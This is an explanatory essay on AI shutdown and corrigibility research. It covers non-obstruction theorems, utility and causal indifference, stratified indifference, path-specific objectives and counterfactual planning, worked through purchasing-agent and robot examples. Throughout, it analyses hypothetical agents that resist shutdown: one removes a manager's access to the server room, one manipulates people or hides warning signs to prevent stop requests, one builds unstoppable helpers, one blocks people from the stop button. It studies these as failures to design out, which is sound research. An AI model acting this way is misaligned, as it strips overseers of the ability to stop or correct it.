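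The inequality must be non-strict (≥). Carey prints it this way in the thesis version, but a strict sign can appear when software converts the paper to plain text. An agent that always stops is obedient and ensures vigilance, and it gives the human exactly E[U₀]. Under a strict inequality, this agent would count as obstructive, which would make the main theorem about non-obstruction false.

The baseline E[U₀] includes any damage the agent did at D1, so the indispensable purchasing agent easily outperforms shutdown, even though the company would have done better never to switch it on.

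Some changes of mind would make any obedient agent look obstructive. Suppose the company no longer wants purchases, so a good evening's orders are now worth −10, but the manager still requests a stop only on bad evenings. An obedient agent then gives the company 0.6 × (−10) = −6 on average, while stopping every evening would give 0. The manager is at fault for not requesting a stop on good evenings too.

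Carey and Everitt therefore consider only vigilance-preserving changes. Let ε be one possible set of values for all the random terms in the model. A change preserves vigilance if, for every ε, a human who was vigilant before the change is still vigilant after it. This can fail because the human now pays less attention. It can also fail because the human used to be happy for the agent to continue, and so was vigilant without any effort, but now has something to watch for.

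### Why non-obstruction requires obedience and vigilance

The theorem says that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance *if and only if* it is non-obstructive under all vigilance-preserving changes.

Obedience and vigilance together imply non-obstruction. Under any such change, vigilance still holds by assumption. Obedience still holds too, because the agent's response to a request doesn't depend on the human's utility, which is downstream of both H and S, and because do(H=0) overrides the function by which the human now decides what to ask. The probability of stopping under do(H=0) is therefore still 1. (The published proof has 0 on this line, which must be a slip.) The earlier proof that the human benefits then gives E[U] ≥ E[U₀] without assuming caution.

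For the other direction, the proof takes a policy that fails one of the conditions and constructs a change of mind that exposes the failure.

If vigilance fails, only the utility changes, not the requests. The human now loses α whenever the agent carries on in a situation where they should have asked it to stop. They should have asked in those situations anyway, so the change preserves vigilance. But the agent sometimes carries on in one of them, because otherwise vigilance would not have failed. If α is large enough, E[U] falls below E[U₀], which the loss does not affect.

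If obedience fails, there is some situation in which the agent might ignore an imposed request. The proof changes the human's behavior so that they make the request in that situation, and subtracts α from their utility each time the agent ignores a request. This penalty applies only where the human has asked for a stop, so it gives them no new reason to ask in other situations. Again, a large enough α makes the agent worse than shutdown.

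This partly confirms Dennis's conjecture. An agent that is non-obstructive under all these changes must be obedient and ensure vigilance, but it need not be cautious, so it can still protect itself by becoming indispensable. Non-obstruction is therefore weaker than shutdown instructability.

### A user who wants to be obeyed

Shutdown alignment does not guarantee non-obstruction, as manipulate-invert shows. Carey and Everitt imagine a user who no longer cares about the conversation and only wants the chatbot to obey. Their reported figures follow from a utility of +1 when the chatbot follows the request (S=H) and −1 when it does not. The rest of the example is unchanged, so manipulation still flips the user's request.

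| User | Request | Chatbot | Utility | Utility if an intervention stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L=1 | Stop | Carries on | −1 | +1 |
| L=0 | Carry on | Stops | −1 | −1 |
| Average | | | **−1** | **0** |

The change preserves vigilance, because stopping would be better only for the user with L=1, and that user does ask the chatbot to stop. The chatbot still yields −1, while shutdown would yield 0, so it is obstructive. A chatbot that respects and obeys the user would yield +1.

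Alignment might still be enough for non-obstruction over some narrower class of changes. Carey and Everitt point out that an instructable agent would be non-obstructive over the same class, because it is also aligned. They conclude that alignment needs less oversight but instructability protects human autonomy better, so instructability could be useful even if designers had the human's true utility function and could build an agent to maximize it.

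The model changes the user's utility function while the agent's policy stays fixed, so the agent can learn of the change only through the request. Real people reveal what they want in many other ways, and an aligned agent that noticed these signs and adjusted would obstruct people less than the theorem suggests. Still, an explicit request matters most when the agent has misread all the other signs, and an agent that relies on its own reading would ignore the request in exactly those cases.

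### What one lapse costs

A single lapse, however unlikely, breaks the guarantee of non-obstruction, because the equivalence theorem covers every possible utility function and so sets no limit on how much harm the lapse could do.

Suppose the purchasing agent obeys every request except on one kind of good evening, which occurs once in a thousand evenings and on which the manager has never asked for a stop. The manager now has a reason to ask on such an evening, and being ignored costs the company α. The expected value is 0.599 × 10 − 0.001α = 5.99 − 0.001α, compared with 0 for stopping the agent every time. The agent therefore does worse than shutdown only if α is greater than 5,990.

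Testing cannot establish that a probability is exactly one. Even if a system obeys 3,000 imposed requests in a row, the result is compatible with a failure rate of about one in a thousand at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Vigilance is even harder to establish because it depends on human attention.

An agent built to meet the conditions exactly might also be useless. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximizes the agent's reward subject to obedience, ensured vigilance and caution, where the first two must hold with probability one. Suppose the manager sees every bad sign but fails to act on 1 per cent of them, and the agent cannot see the signs itself. If the agent runs whenever the manager is silent, the expected value is 6 − 0.4 × 0.01 × 20 = 5.92. But any silence might be a lapse, so an agent that has to rule out lapses completely must stop every evening, and the company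 gets 0.

A less strict guarantee follows from the same reasoning as the original proof. Let p be the probability that the agent carries on in a situation where, on what the human can see, it should have stopped. Let B be the most that carrying on can ever cost the human compared with stopping. Then

E[U] ≥ E[U₀] − pB.

The two sides are equal whenever the agent stops, and the human loses nothing in expectation where continuing is at least as good on average. Any expected loss therefore comes from the lapses and is at most pB. Nayebi extends the bound for the one-round off-switch game to agents that create other agents over a long period. The design uses separately learned objectives for deference, access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. If the errors in learning and planning are small, the probability of violating any of the safety criteria stays bounded.

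A bound of this kind lets designers decide how much reliability the stakes require. But p has to be small after a change of mind as well as before it. For the purchasing agent that would dismiss requests on good evenings, p is currently 0, but it would rise to 0.6 if a new owner wanted all purchasing frozen. Designers could not have predicted this from a long record of obeying ordinary requests, but they would probably have discovered it within a few tries by imposing requests on random evenings.

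## Causal indifference: planning as if the request were set from outside

Under causal indifference, an agent uses imposed requests in its own planning, whereas so far they have served only to test an agent. The agent prepares both for a stop request and for being left alone, and it scores each case as if someone outside the situation had decided which one occurs. Carey and Everitt credit the idea to Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher who described it and two of its failures in 2016.

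### The predecessor, utility indifference

The older proposal compensates the agent for being stopped. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) adjusts the utility of every world in which a chosen event happens, subtracting the average for such worlds and adding the average for worlds with the same history in which the event does not happen. The agent then gains nothing by making the event more or less likely. For a stop request, let Rᴺ be the reward for the normal task and Rˢ the reward for shutting down properly. The compensation is E[Rᴺ | H=1] − E[Rˢ | H=0]. Because the second term is subtracted, an agent that wrecks its own stop mechanism loses nothing, since E[Rˢ | H=0] falls and the compensation rises by the same amount. Before the principal answers, the agent therefore maximizes E[Rᴺ | H=1], the value of its task in the cases where no request arrives. It does not prepare for a request,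 and it may build helpers that nobody can stop.

### Fixing the odds of a request

An obvious repair is to give both cases a fixed weight, so that the agent has to care about each of them whatever the real odds are. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a survey of the early proposals, considers an agent that picks the action a with the highest value of

0.75 × E[Rᴺ | a, H=1] + 0.25 × E[Rˢ | a, H=0].

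Because the formula conditions on the request, this agent can gain by changing the circumstances in which the request comes, though not by changing how often it comes. Suppose an asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. The agent takes control of its stop button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. There is then no strike in any of the cases where the button stays up, so the first term goes up. Similarly, the agent could buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and plan as if it had a 75 per cent chance of winning.

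The trick no longer works if interventions replace the conditions. Under do(H=1), the button stays up whether or not the asteroid strikes, so the commitment doesn't change the 99 per cent chance of a strike. Armstrong (2017), in *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, at first raised the lottery problem against causal counterfactuals as well, but withdrew the objection after Taylor replied that only the conditioning version has this problem.

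### The three-sided die

Taylor's construction produces the interventions with an ordinary random event. An agent has a stop button that somebody can press only at a particular time t. If the button goes down (H=0), the agent should pursue Rˢ, and if it stays up (H=1), Rᴺ. A hidden three-sided die X decides whether the button works normally:

- With a very small probability ε, the die shows "block", and an invisible mechanism holds the button up however hard anyone pushes.
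- With the same probability ε, it shows "force", and the mechanism pulls the button down even if nobody touches it.
- With probability 1 − 2ε, it shows a blank face and the mechanism does nothing.

The agent can see the button but not the die. Its utility is

U = q[X=block]Rᴺ + (1 − q)[X=force]Rˢ,

where each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and q is a weight between 0 and 1. When the die is blank, which it nearly always is, the agent's utility is zero whatever it does.

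The die depends on nothing else in the world, and the two rare faces override everything that normally moves the button. Supposing that the die shows "block" is therefore the same as intervening to hold the button up, so the expected utility is

E[U] = ε(q E[Rᴺ | do(H=1)] + (1 − q) E[Rˢ | do(H=0)]).

The factor ε multiplies every plan's score equally, so it can be dropped. The remaining expression does not involve the die, so nobody has to build the mechanism. Carey and Everitt's algorithm for causal indifference uses this objective with equal weights.

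The die helps show that this agent need not have any false beliefs. It can know that the die is almost certainly blank and that the button will go down if and only if the principal presses it. But it has nothing at stake when the die is blank, so it acts exactly like an agent that believes a weighted coin sets the button.

A real die would add another problem, because the agent would want to bet on it. *All the indifference designs*, a comparison of such proposals, makes an exception for bets of this kind when it discusses an earlier design with a rare event. Taylor's agent would give up any amount of money if the die landed on the blank face in return for a penny if it landed on either of the other two. The do() version avoids this because it has no die.

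### What the agent does before and after the answer

Until time t, the agent looks for plans that score well on the weighted average of the two objectives. Suppose the purchasing agent must choose in the afternoon between a year-long supply contract and a monthly order, and the manager will decide that evening whether to shut the agent down. The shutdown objective here includes the cost of winding down the orders.

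| Choice | Value if the button is held up | Value if the button is held down | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-long contract | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| Monthly order | 8 | −1 | **3.5** |

A utility-indifferent agent considers only the cases without a request and signs the contract. The causally indifferent agent places the monthly order. If it can wait until it knows whether the button has been pressed, and sign the contract then at a loss of 2 from the delay, it will wait, because waiting has an expected utility of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4. In general, this agent puts off important decisions until after t and meanwhile gathers resources that would help with either objective.

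The agent has no reason to press the button or to guard it, because pushing has no effect in either of the cases it cares about. If it sees the button down, the only case that still matters is the one in which the die shows "force", so it pursues Rˢ and stops. If the button is up, it pursues Rᴺ.

The term with do(H=0) also gives the agent a reason to keep its stop mechanism working. *Stop buttons and causal graphs*, which arrived at the design independently, compares two robots whose stop button will not work until somebody repairs a circuit breaker. A robot that assumes the button will stay up expects to gain nothing from the repair, while one that assigns each position a probability of one half, whatever the robot does, will accept a small loss to make it. The second robot will also make a small effort to find out whether anyone has pressed the button. It will not go out of its way to press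 the button, but it will not avoid stepping on it if somebody leaves it on the floor.

The same method covers other agents that the agent creates. Let Rˢ be −k if the agent or anything it has built is still running, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a helper without an off switch would raise the value of the task from 10 to 12. With equal weights, the agent rejects this helper whenever k is more than 2, because under do(H=0) the helper keeps running and the agent incurs the penalty. If the helper instead fails to stop one time in a hundred, the expected penalty is k/100, so k must be above 200 to rule it out. Carey and Everitt prove that if some policy is obedient, a large enough k makes the agent obedient too, and that the agent is fully shutdown instructable if its policy also happens to ensure vigilance and caution.

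### Choosing the weights

Equal weights can be far from the actual probabilities. If the manager stops the purchasing agent on only one evening in a hundred, the year-long contract has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 6 = 9.84, and the monthly order 7.91. The agent gives up almost 2 for flexibility it rarely needs. Moving q towards 1 reduces this loss but brings the agent closer to utility indifference, under which it would make no preparations for being stopped.

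It seems natural to use the true probability of a request instead. Taylor and Olah (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, had already tried this before Taylor described the die. In the version for policies, an agent with policy π scores an alternative policy π′ as

v(π′) = Σₕ P(H=h | π) × E[U | do(H=h), π′].

An alternative policy is scored by what would happen after each answer under the alternative, weighted by how likely that answer is under the current policy. The current policy is acceptable if no alternative scores higher with these weights. For the original version, in which the agent chooses probabilities for its actions, Taylor and Olah use a standard fixed-point theorem to prove that an acceptable policy always exists, though the agent may have to randomize.

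Their own example shows how odd the solution can be. The agent has four options, and its operators press the shutdown button if it makes ten paperclips.

| Option | Where the button really ends up | Score if held up | Score if held down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Up | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Down | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 clips | Down | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 clips | Up | 9 | 0 |

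Each option makes another one better. If the agent shuts down, the button stays up, and making ten clips would have been better. If it makes ten clips, the button goes down, and shutting down would have been better. The only stable choice is to toss a fair coin between these two, which the agent scores at 5. Its real utility is 0 however the coin lands, because it shuts down when nobody wants it to and makes clips when somebody wants it to shut down. A fixed q avoids this circularity, but the agent may then be using the wrong odds.

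### Bad bets

In the first of the two failures Taylor describes, other people can profit from the way the agent plans. Under do(H=1), the button stays up regardless of what the manager wants, so the agent plans as if the manager's intentions and the button's position were unrelated.

Suppose the manager means to stop the purchasing agent on 40 per cent of evenings and always presses the button on those evenings. A trader who knows how the agent plans offers it a bet that counts only if the button stays up. The agent wins 2 if the manager meant to press the button and pays 1 otherwise. It values the bet at 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = +0.2 and accepts. But the button stays up only when the manager did not mean to press it, so the agent pays 1 every evening it keeps running and never wins. *Stop buttons and causal graphs* marks the design as obsolete because of problems like this.

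The agent also misjudges bets on the button itself. If money counts equally under both objectives, its odds come from q, so with equal weights it will bet at nearly even odds on a request that actually comes once in a hundred evenings. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* (Audere, 2023) describes a more extreme bet that the utility-indifferent agent would accept: one extra paperclip if the button stays up, against a million destroyed if it goes down. A causally indifferent agent would also take this bet if its shutdown objective ignored paperclips, but so would an agent with the same two objectives and the correct odds, because it would have nothing to lose once stopped. Only the trader's bet and the even-odds bet result from treating the button as independent.

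Audere proves that no agent can be indifferent to an event and also bet sensibly on it in every situation. The proof's first condition, *sane pure bets*, requires that if two actions make shutdown equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility. The second, *weak indifference*, requires that if one action is better than another both given shutdown and given no shutdown, the agent prefers it, regardless of how the two actions change the odds of shutdown. Audere's example is about bets on a war, and a commenter adapted it to shutdown. In that version, the agent can look safe or dangerous to its evaluators, and it can do long-term work that is useful if it keeps running or cautious work that is useful if it is stopped. Combining a dangerous look with cautious work, or a safe look with long-term work, lowers utility by an extra 0.1.

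| Conduct | Value if it runs on | Value if stopped | Chance of running on | Expected value | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks dangerous, long-term work | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Looks dangerous, cautious work | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Looks safe, cautious work | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Looks safe, long-term work | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

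An agent that looks dangerous will probably be stopped, so sane betting favours cautious work over long-term work. Weak indifference then favours looking safe while doing the same cautious work, which is 0.1 better whether or not the agent is stopped. But an agent that looks safe will probably keep running, so sane betting favours long-term work. Weak indifference then favours looking dangerous while doing that long-term work, again by 0.1. This is the option the agent started with, so its preferences are circular.

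Causal indifference avoids the circularity by accepting bad bets. With equal weights, the agent picks one of the two options that score 0.5 but have a real expected value of 0.1, rather than one of the two worth 0.8. Some bad bets are therefore unavoidable for any agent that refuses to give up expected value to change its odds of being stopped. The theorem does not justify the trader's bet, though, because the agent in that example cannot influence whether the manager presses the button.

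One commenter rejects the sane-bets condition. An AI meant to improve human intelligence could run careful studies, or it could release a virus that works faster and also makes people love the AI and never want to stop it. Shutdown is about equally unlikely either way, so the condition favours the virus. The commenter proposes a weighted sum with do() in place of conditioning, which is Taylor's objective again. The commenter suspects that no utility function represents it, but Taylor's die supplies one. The change may not help with the virus, which still does more for the normal task when the button is fixed as unpressed and loses points only if the shutdown objective penalizes what it has done to people.

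A more recent proposal, from Thornley (2025) in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, is to train agents to have preferences only between courses of action that last equally long. Thornley proves that, together with other conditions, this leads an agent to maximize expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of being stopped sooner or later, and argues that such an agent can be both useful and easy to shut down. The agent would presumably also make poor bets about when it will be stopped. If that is the only drawback, it may well be acceptable, because people can keep an agent from making such bets more easily than they can keep it away from its own off switch.

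### Preparing for a button that fails

The second failure is more dangerous. When the agent plans for do(H=1), it assumes the button stays up even on evenings when the manager tries to press it. A manager who presses a stop button to no effect will try something else.

Suppose this manager would go to the server room and cut the power, reducing the value of the task from 10 to 0. With the button held up, this happens on 40 per cent of evenings, so the task has an expected value of 6. The agent can give up 1 unit of value to have the manager's name taken off the list of people with a key to the room, which makes the task worth 9. The agent gains 3 in this case and loses nothing with the button held down, where it would stop anyway, so it removes the manager's access. In reality the button works and the manager would not have needed the server room, but the company has lost its backup for when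 the button does break.

In Taylor's own version, the humans would resort to bombs, so the agent psychologically manipulates them beforehand to prevent it. Taylor credits the problem to Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early AI risk researcher. *All the indifference designs* attributes it to comparing the wrong pair of worlds. Designers want to compare people who choose to press the button with people who choose not to, but the construction replaces the second group with people who pressed it and failed. Armstrong adds that these people might also be panicking because something very improbable had just happened.

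Telling people to do nothing when the button fails would remove the agent's motive. Taylor thought this was brittle and unrealistic. It would also mean giving up every other way of stopping the agent.

Designers could instead intervene one step earlier, on the manager's instruction rather than the physical button. In the imagined world the manager gives no instruction to stop, so nobody presses a button that doesn't work. This helps, but it leaves the manager's reasons in place. On 40 per cent of evenings the imagined manager has seen orders from unknown suppliers and says nothing, for no reason included in the model. That manager might still phone the bank and freeze the account, so the agent still has an incentive to prevent the call.

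### Ignoring warning signs

A commenter on Taylor and Olah's post found a third failure, which appears even when the agent cannot influence the button. Somebody tosses a fair coin. The agent sees the result and makes either a paperclip or a staple. The button then goes down on heads and stays up on tails. A paperclip is worth α if the button goes down, a staple is worth β if it stays up, and anything else is worth 0.

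The agent ought to make a clip after heads and a staple after tails. But under either intervention the button has nothing to do with the coin, so seeing heads tells the agent nothing about the button's position. The score of a policy reduces to

½ (α × P(clip) + β × P(staple)),

and the coin has disappeared from it. With α = 6 and β = 4, the four possible strategies compare as follows.

| Strategy | Agent's score | Real expected utility |
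|---|---|---|
| Always make a clip | **3** | 3 |
| Always make a staple | 2 | 2 |
| Clip after heads, staple after tails | 2.5 | **5** |
| Staple after heads, clip after tails | 2.5 | 0 |

The agent always makes clips. It gives the best and worst strategies the same score. The best strategy is acceptable to it only if α and β are equal, and then the other three are equally acceptable.

For a stop request, the coin stands for any evidence that a request is coming. The commenter's examples include people reaching for the button several turns before they press it and lightning striking the AI. A sensible agent would take such signs as evidence that something was wrong and begin to wind down. A causally indifferent agent stops when the button is pressed, but until then it carries on as if it had seen nothing, and any harm it is doing continues. The robot in *Stop buttons and causal graphs* likewise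 ignores a human hand moving towards its button.

The natural fix is to set the weights from the evidence so far, so that the agent gives a request a probability of one after heads and zero after tails. One difficulty, raised in a discussion under *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a short response to Taylor and Olah's post, is that such an agent may want to change itself into one that no longer updates. In the coin example, the agent gives a request a probability of one half before the toss. It can foresee that after updating it will make a clip on heads and a staple on tails, but it currently scores that strategy at 2.5 and always making clips at 3. If it can rewrite its own code, it will therefore commit itself to clips before the coin lands, and its real expected utility will fall from 5 to 3.

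### Cutting fewer arrows

Taylor attributes both the bad bets and the resistance problem to the agent ignoring nearly all of the actual probability, which gives it strange views about how the button correlates with what people intend and do. The coin example has the same cause. An intervention on the request cuts every arrow that leads into it: those from the agent's conduct, the manager's intentions, the signs the manager has seen and the coin. Indifference requires cutting only the arrow from the agent's conduct. Cutting the others leads to the trader's bet, the lost key and the ignored coin. It does not explain the circle of preferences in Audere's proof, which arises as soon as the agent disregards its own effect on the odds.

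Stratified indifference, which Armstrong proposed in 2017, leaves the other arrows in place. It starts from a default action, such as doing nothing, and divides the possible worlds by whether people would have asked for a stop if the agent had taken that action. The agent scores its plans by Rˢ in the worlds where they would have asked and by Rᴺ in the rest, whatever people ask in response to what it actually does. In the coin example, people would have asked for a stop in exactly the worlds where the coin lands heads. Making a clip after heads and a staple after tails then scores 3 + 2 = 5, its true value, and the agent chooses it.

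Taylor's replies to Armstrong identified two weaknesses. People would rarely stop an AI that did nothing, so with that default the first group is almost empty and the agent again plans mainly for being left alone. The second weakness appears if some people are impatient enough to switch off even an idle machine, while patient people would let it be. The agent then aims to find out which kind of person it is dealing with. If it is sure that its principal is patient, and the principal presses the button in response to something it has just done, it will ignore the request. Armstrong agreed that the design has this consequence.

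## Path-specific objectives: planning as if the human's decision followed a default action

Stratified indifference is one of several designs that depend on what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action. The designs differ in how they determine this and in whether they still take the human's actual decision into account.

### The wristband robot

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, imagine a concert venue that sells alcohol. Half the guests are adults, and a guest's looks correctly indicate whether they are an adult two times in three. A robot at the entrance can give a guest a wristband, withhold it or ask for ID. Asking for ID lowers the robot's reward by 1. If it doesn't ask, there is a 1 per cent chance that a human checks the guest, corrects any mistake and deducts 1 from the robot's reward. The robot later works at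 the bar, where it gains 1 for serving a guest with a wristband and loses 1 for serving a guest without one.

If only the fines at the entrance counted, the robot would give wristbands only to guests who look adult. Giving a wristband to such a guest carries an expected fine of 1/300, and withholding it carries 2/300. But the robot also earns from selling drinks to guests with wristbands. Giving wristbands only to guests who look adult earns 149/300, or about 0.50 per guest, while giving them to everyone earns 0.99. The robot therefore gives wristbands to everyone, including children, so that it can sell them drinks.

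### Rewarding what would have happened

Armstrong and O'Rourke's first remedy is the policy counterfactual. The bar reward no longer depends on whether the guest has a wristband (X). It depends on whether the guest would have had one if the robot had followed a default policy π₀ (Y). Given everything the robot has observed so far, h, the probability of Y is

P(Y | h) = Σₛ P(s | h) × P(X | s, π₀),

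where s ranges over the possible starting situations. The robot first works out how likely each starting situation is, and then how likely a wristband would have been in each under the default policy. Its actions can reveal the starting situation but cannot change it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event like Y "unriggable", meaning that its expected probability is the same under every policy the agent might follow.

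The default policy is to ask every guest for ID. This policy would perform poorly, with an expected reward of −1 per guest, but the robot never has to follow it. Under it, adults get wristbands and minors do not, so Y means that the guest is an adult. This removes the incentive to hand out extra wristbands, as the expected rewards for a young-looking guest show.

| Choice at the entrance | Reward based on the actual wristband | Reward based on the default policy |
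|---|---|---|
| Give a wristband | **0.987** | −0.007 |
| Withhold it | 0 | **0** |
| Ask for ID | −0.667 | −0.667 |

The robot now gives wristbands to guests who look adult and serves the guests it believes are adults. Minors who get a drink make up 16.5 per cent of all guests, down from 49.5 per cent. In the remaining cases, the robot mistakes minors who look older for adults.

Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the method is seriously limited because it does not let people use X to control the agent in the actual world. Suppose a guard takes the wristband from an adult who is already drunk. The robot keeps serving this guest, who would have had a wristband under the default policy. Likewise, the agent would stop if its principal *would have* asked it to under the default policy, and an actual request would matter only as evidence of whether the principal would have asked.

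### Using events the agent cannot influence

The second remedy, the causal counterfactual, restores this control. It needs two unriggable events, Y₁, which can happen only if X does, and Y₀, which can happen only if X does not. P(Y₁ | h) must never exceed the lowest probability of X that the agent could bring about after h, and P(Y₀ | h) must never exceed the lowest probability of not-X that it could bring about. At least one of the two events must always remain possible from the agent's point of view. The agent gets one reward if Y₁ happens, another if Y₀ happens, and nothing otherwise.

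In the concert example, Y₁ means that a human checks the guest and finds an adult, and Y₀ means that a human checks and finds a minor. Serving a drink earns 1 in the first case, loses 1 in the second and earns 0 in the other 99 per cent of cases, when no human checks. When the robot at the bar sees a wristband, it can infer that *if* a human checked this guest, the guest is an adult, so it serves them. If there is no wristband, it refuses by the same reasoning. At the entrance, the expected reward from serving a young-looking guest is 1/300 whatever the robot does, so its choice there depends only on the fine and the cost of asking for ID.

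The robot therefore follows the actual wristband but has no reason to hand out more wristbands. The human checks serve the same purpose as the rare faces of Taylor's die, but they are part of the venue's normal routine. The robot must not be able to influence them. It also must not be able to tell that a guest has escaped them, because it would then have nothing to gain or lose. The events must also account for every way a guest can gain or lose a wristband. If guards take wristbands from drunk adults, passing an ID check no longer guarantees a wristband, and the designers have to find a different Y₁.

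### Delicate state and the default action

Farquhar and colleagues extend the use of a default to any part of the world that an agent should not use as a means to an end. They call such a part *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are an example, since it may be wrong to rank them. Another is a measure that someone else uses to judge the agent's performance. A stop request resembles the second example, because designers don't want to reward the agent for either answer.

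Their solution, the path-specific objective, counts only those effects of an action that travel along permitted causal paths. It builds on a definition that the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave in 2001. Let a be the action under consideration, ā the default action, Z the delicate state and π the policy the agent expects to follow later. The agent scores a by

E[U with Z as ā would have set it | a, π].

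This is a nested counterfactual like the one in the definition of an instrumental control incentive, but here it is the agent's goal. The delicate state develops as if the agent had taken the default action, while everything else depends on the agent's actual action.

The proof that the incentive goes is short:

1. Fixing the later decisions by π leaves a model with a single decision.
2. Delete every arrow through which the action, or anything it changes, could reach the delicate state, now or later.
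3. There is now no directed path from the action to Z, so the graphical test allows no instrumental control incentive on Z.
4. In the altered model, every function that used Z receives the value Z would have had under ā. The utility of an action there is therefore exactly the score above.
5. An agent that maximizes this score in the real world is optimal for the altered model, so the altered model is the one that determines its incentives.

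The objective removes the benefit the agent would get from affecting the delicate state, but it does not require the agent to keep that state constant or avoid affecting it.

### Barging past someone to reach an ice cream

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and trying it achieves nothing while they are there. The agent can also push the person into a river, which earns no reward itself but clears the short route.

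An ordinary agent barges the person aside and then takes the short route, for a total reward of 10. Under a path-specific objective that treats the person as staying where they are now, the short route is worth 0 whether or not the agent barges, so the agent takes the long route. The agent earns less reward this way, which is intended because the reward function doesn't count the harm to the person.

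If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because it always plans from the person's current position. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that acts at random 10 per cent of the time and so sometimes barges by accident. On a corrected reward that subtracts 11 for barging, it averaged 0.9, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent that barges on purpose.

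The example also shows how much the agent's behavior depends on the default action. If the default were to barge, the agent would plan as if the person were about to be in the river. Barging and waiting on the blocked path would both seem to lead to a reward of 10, so the agent would have no reason to prefer waiting to barging, and it would not take the long way.

### The recommender experiment

Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated recommender system that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had published in 2020. The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Small neural networks predict which articles users will click. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and every user grows more interested in whatever they are shown. The simulation runs for 2,000 steps, and every 10 steps copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful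 ones. This favours networks whose earlier recommendations have made users easier to predict.

The experiment treated users' preferences as delicate but left the networks free to gain from loyalty, since building loyalty through good service seems harmless. It changed how the networks were compared, scoring each one as if preferences had followed a default. The researchers tried three defaults:

- Preferences stay as they were at the start.
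- Preferences develop as they would if the recommendations were random.
- Each user's favourite type of article becomes slightly more popular with them at each step.

Over 100 runs, all three reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, and random recommendations reduced it slightly more than the others. Accuracy did not fall noticeably, loyalty changed as before, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. An earlier method, which moved the networks to different users at every step, slowed the drift at first but led to more drift by the end.

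None of the methods stopped the drift. Even purely random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because they showed people the same topics more often. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that removing the incentive reduces the influence it caused.

### The default action and the stop request

For a stop request, the delicate state is the request itself, H, and the path to block runs from the agent's first decision to H. Carey and Everitt describe causal indifference as a special case of a path-specific objective in which the altered model gives H a fixed distribution. A more realistic choice can be the distribution H would have if the agent took a default action.

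Suppose the purchasing agent earns 10 for an evening's trading and 0 for stopping when asked. The default action is to report plainly, in which case the manager asks it to stop on 40 per cent of evenings. The agent can instead hide the bad signs, which prevents all requests but reduces the value of trading to 9.

| Conduct | Real chance of a request | Real expected reward | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|
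| Report plainly | 0.4 | 6 | **6** |
| Hide the bad signs | 0 | **9** | 5.4 |

The agent reports plainly, as a causally indifferent agent would, but its model keeps the link between the manager's intentions and the request. The trader's bet from the previous section paid out only if the manager meant to press the button but the button stayed up. This never happens in the new model, so the agent values the bet at −0.6 and refuses it.

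The manager's actual request still affects the agent's plans. Once the manager has answered, H is in the past and the agent plans from its true value, just as the agent on the path plans from the person's true position. This improves on the policy counterfactual, whose reward depends on the imagined answer even after the manager has given a real one. The agent still needs a reward for stopping when asked.

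The agent's choice then depends largely on the default action. The year-long contract from the previous section is worth 10 if the agent keeps running and −6 if the manager stops it, while the monthly order is worth 8 and −1 in the same two cases.

| Default | Assumed chance of a request | Year-long contract | Monthly order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order as usual and report plainly | 0.4 | 3.6 | **4.4** |
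| Place no orders | 0 | **10** | 8 |
| Assume the present situation continues | 0 | **10** | 8 |

If the default is to place no orders, the agent plans as if no request will come, which is the weakness Taylor found in stratified indifference with a default of doing nothing. Assuming that the present state continues has the same effect, because nobody has asked for a stop yet. Farquhar and colleagues consider a trustworthy policy the most principled default, provided that the designers can simulate its consequences. If the designers can't, they can estimate how the delicate state usually develops, for instance from the manager's past requests. In either case, the estimate must not depend on the action the agent is considering, or the incentive returns.

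### Counterfactual planning and its stop button

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, builds the altered model into the agent's design. One diagram, the *learning world*, describes how the agent really interacts with its surroundings and collects observations. The agent uses these observations to construct a *planning world*, which the designers deliberately make different from reality. It finds the best action in the planning world and performs that action in the real world.

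In the learning world, pressing the emergency stop button switches the agent's program from "go" to "stop", after which it issues no further actions. In the planning world, pressing the button doesn't affect the agent's ability to act, so the agent has no direct incentive to use resources to prevent a press. Its obedience doesn't depend on its reward either, because the program carries out the stop whatever the agent had planned. The program also stops the agent after a time limit, or if its expected utility is so high that it may have become dangerously powerful.

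Holtman distinguishes direct incentives from indirect ones, and this design can leave the indirect ones in place. Suppose an agent whose goal is to make paperclips considers threatening people unless they help. The people in its planning world are modeled on real people, so they would run for the stop button if threatened. The button does nothing in that world, but the threat may still work better if the agent first blocks their way. Holtman answers that overseers should watch for such a move and press the real button before the agent can block them. If the agent predicts that they will always press it in time, the incentive disappears. Otherwise, the limit on expected utility may or may not stop the plan.

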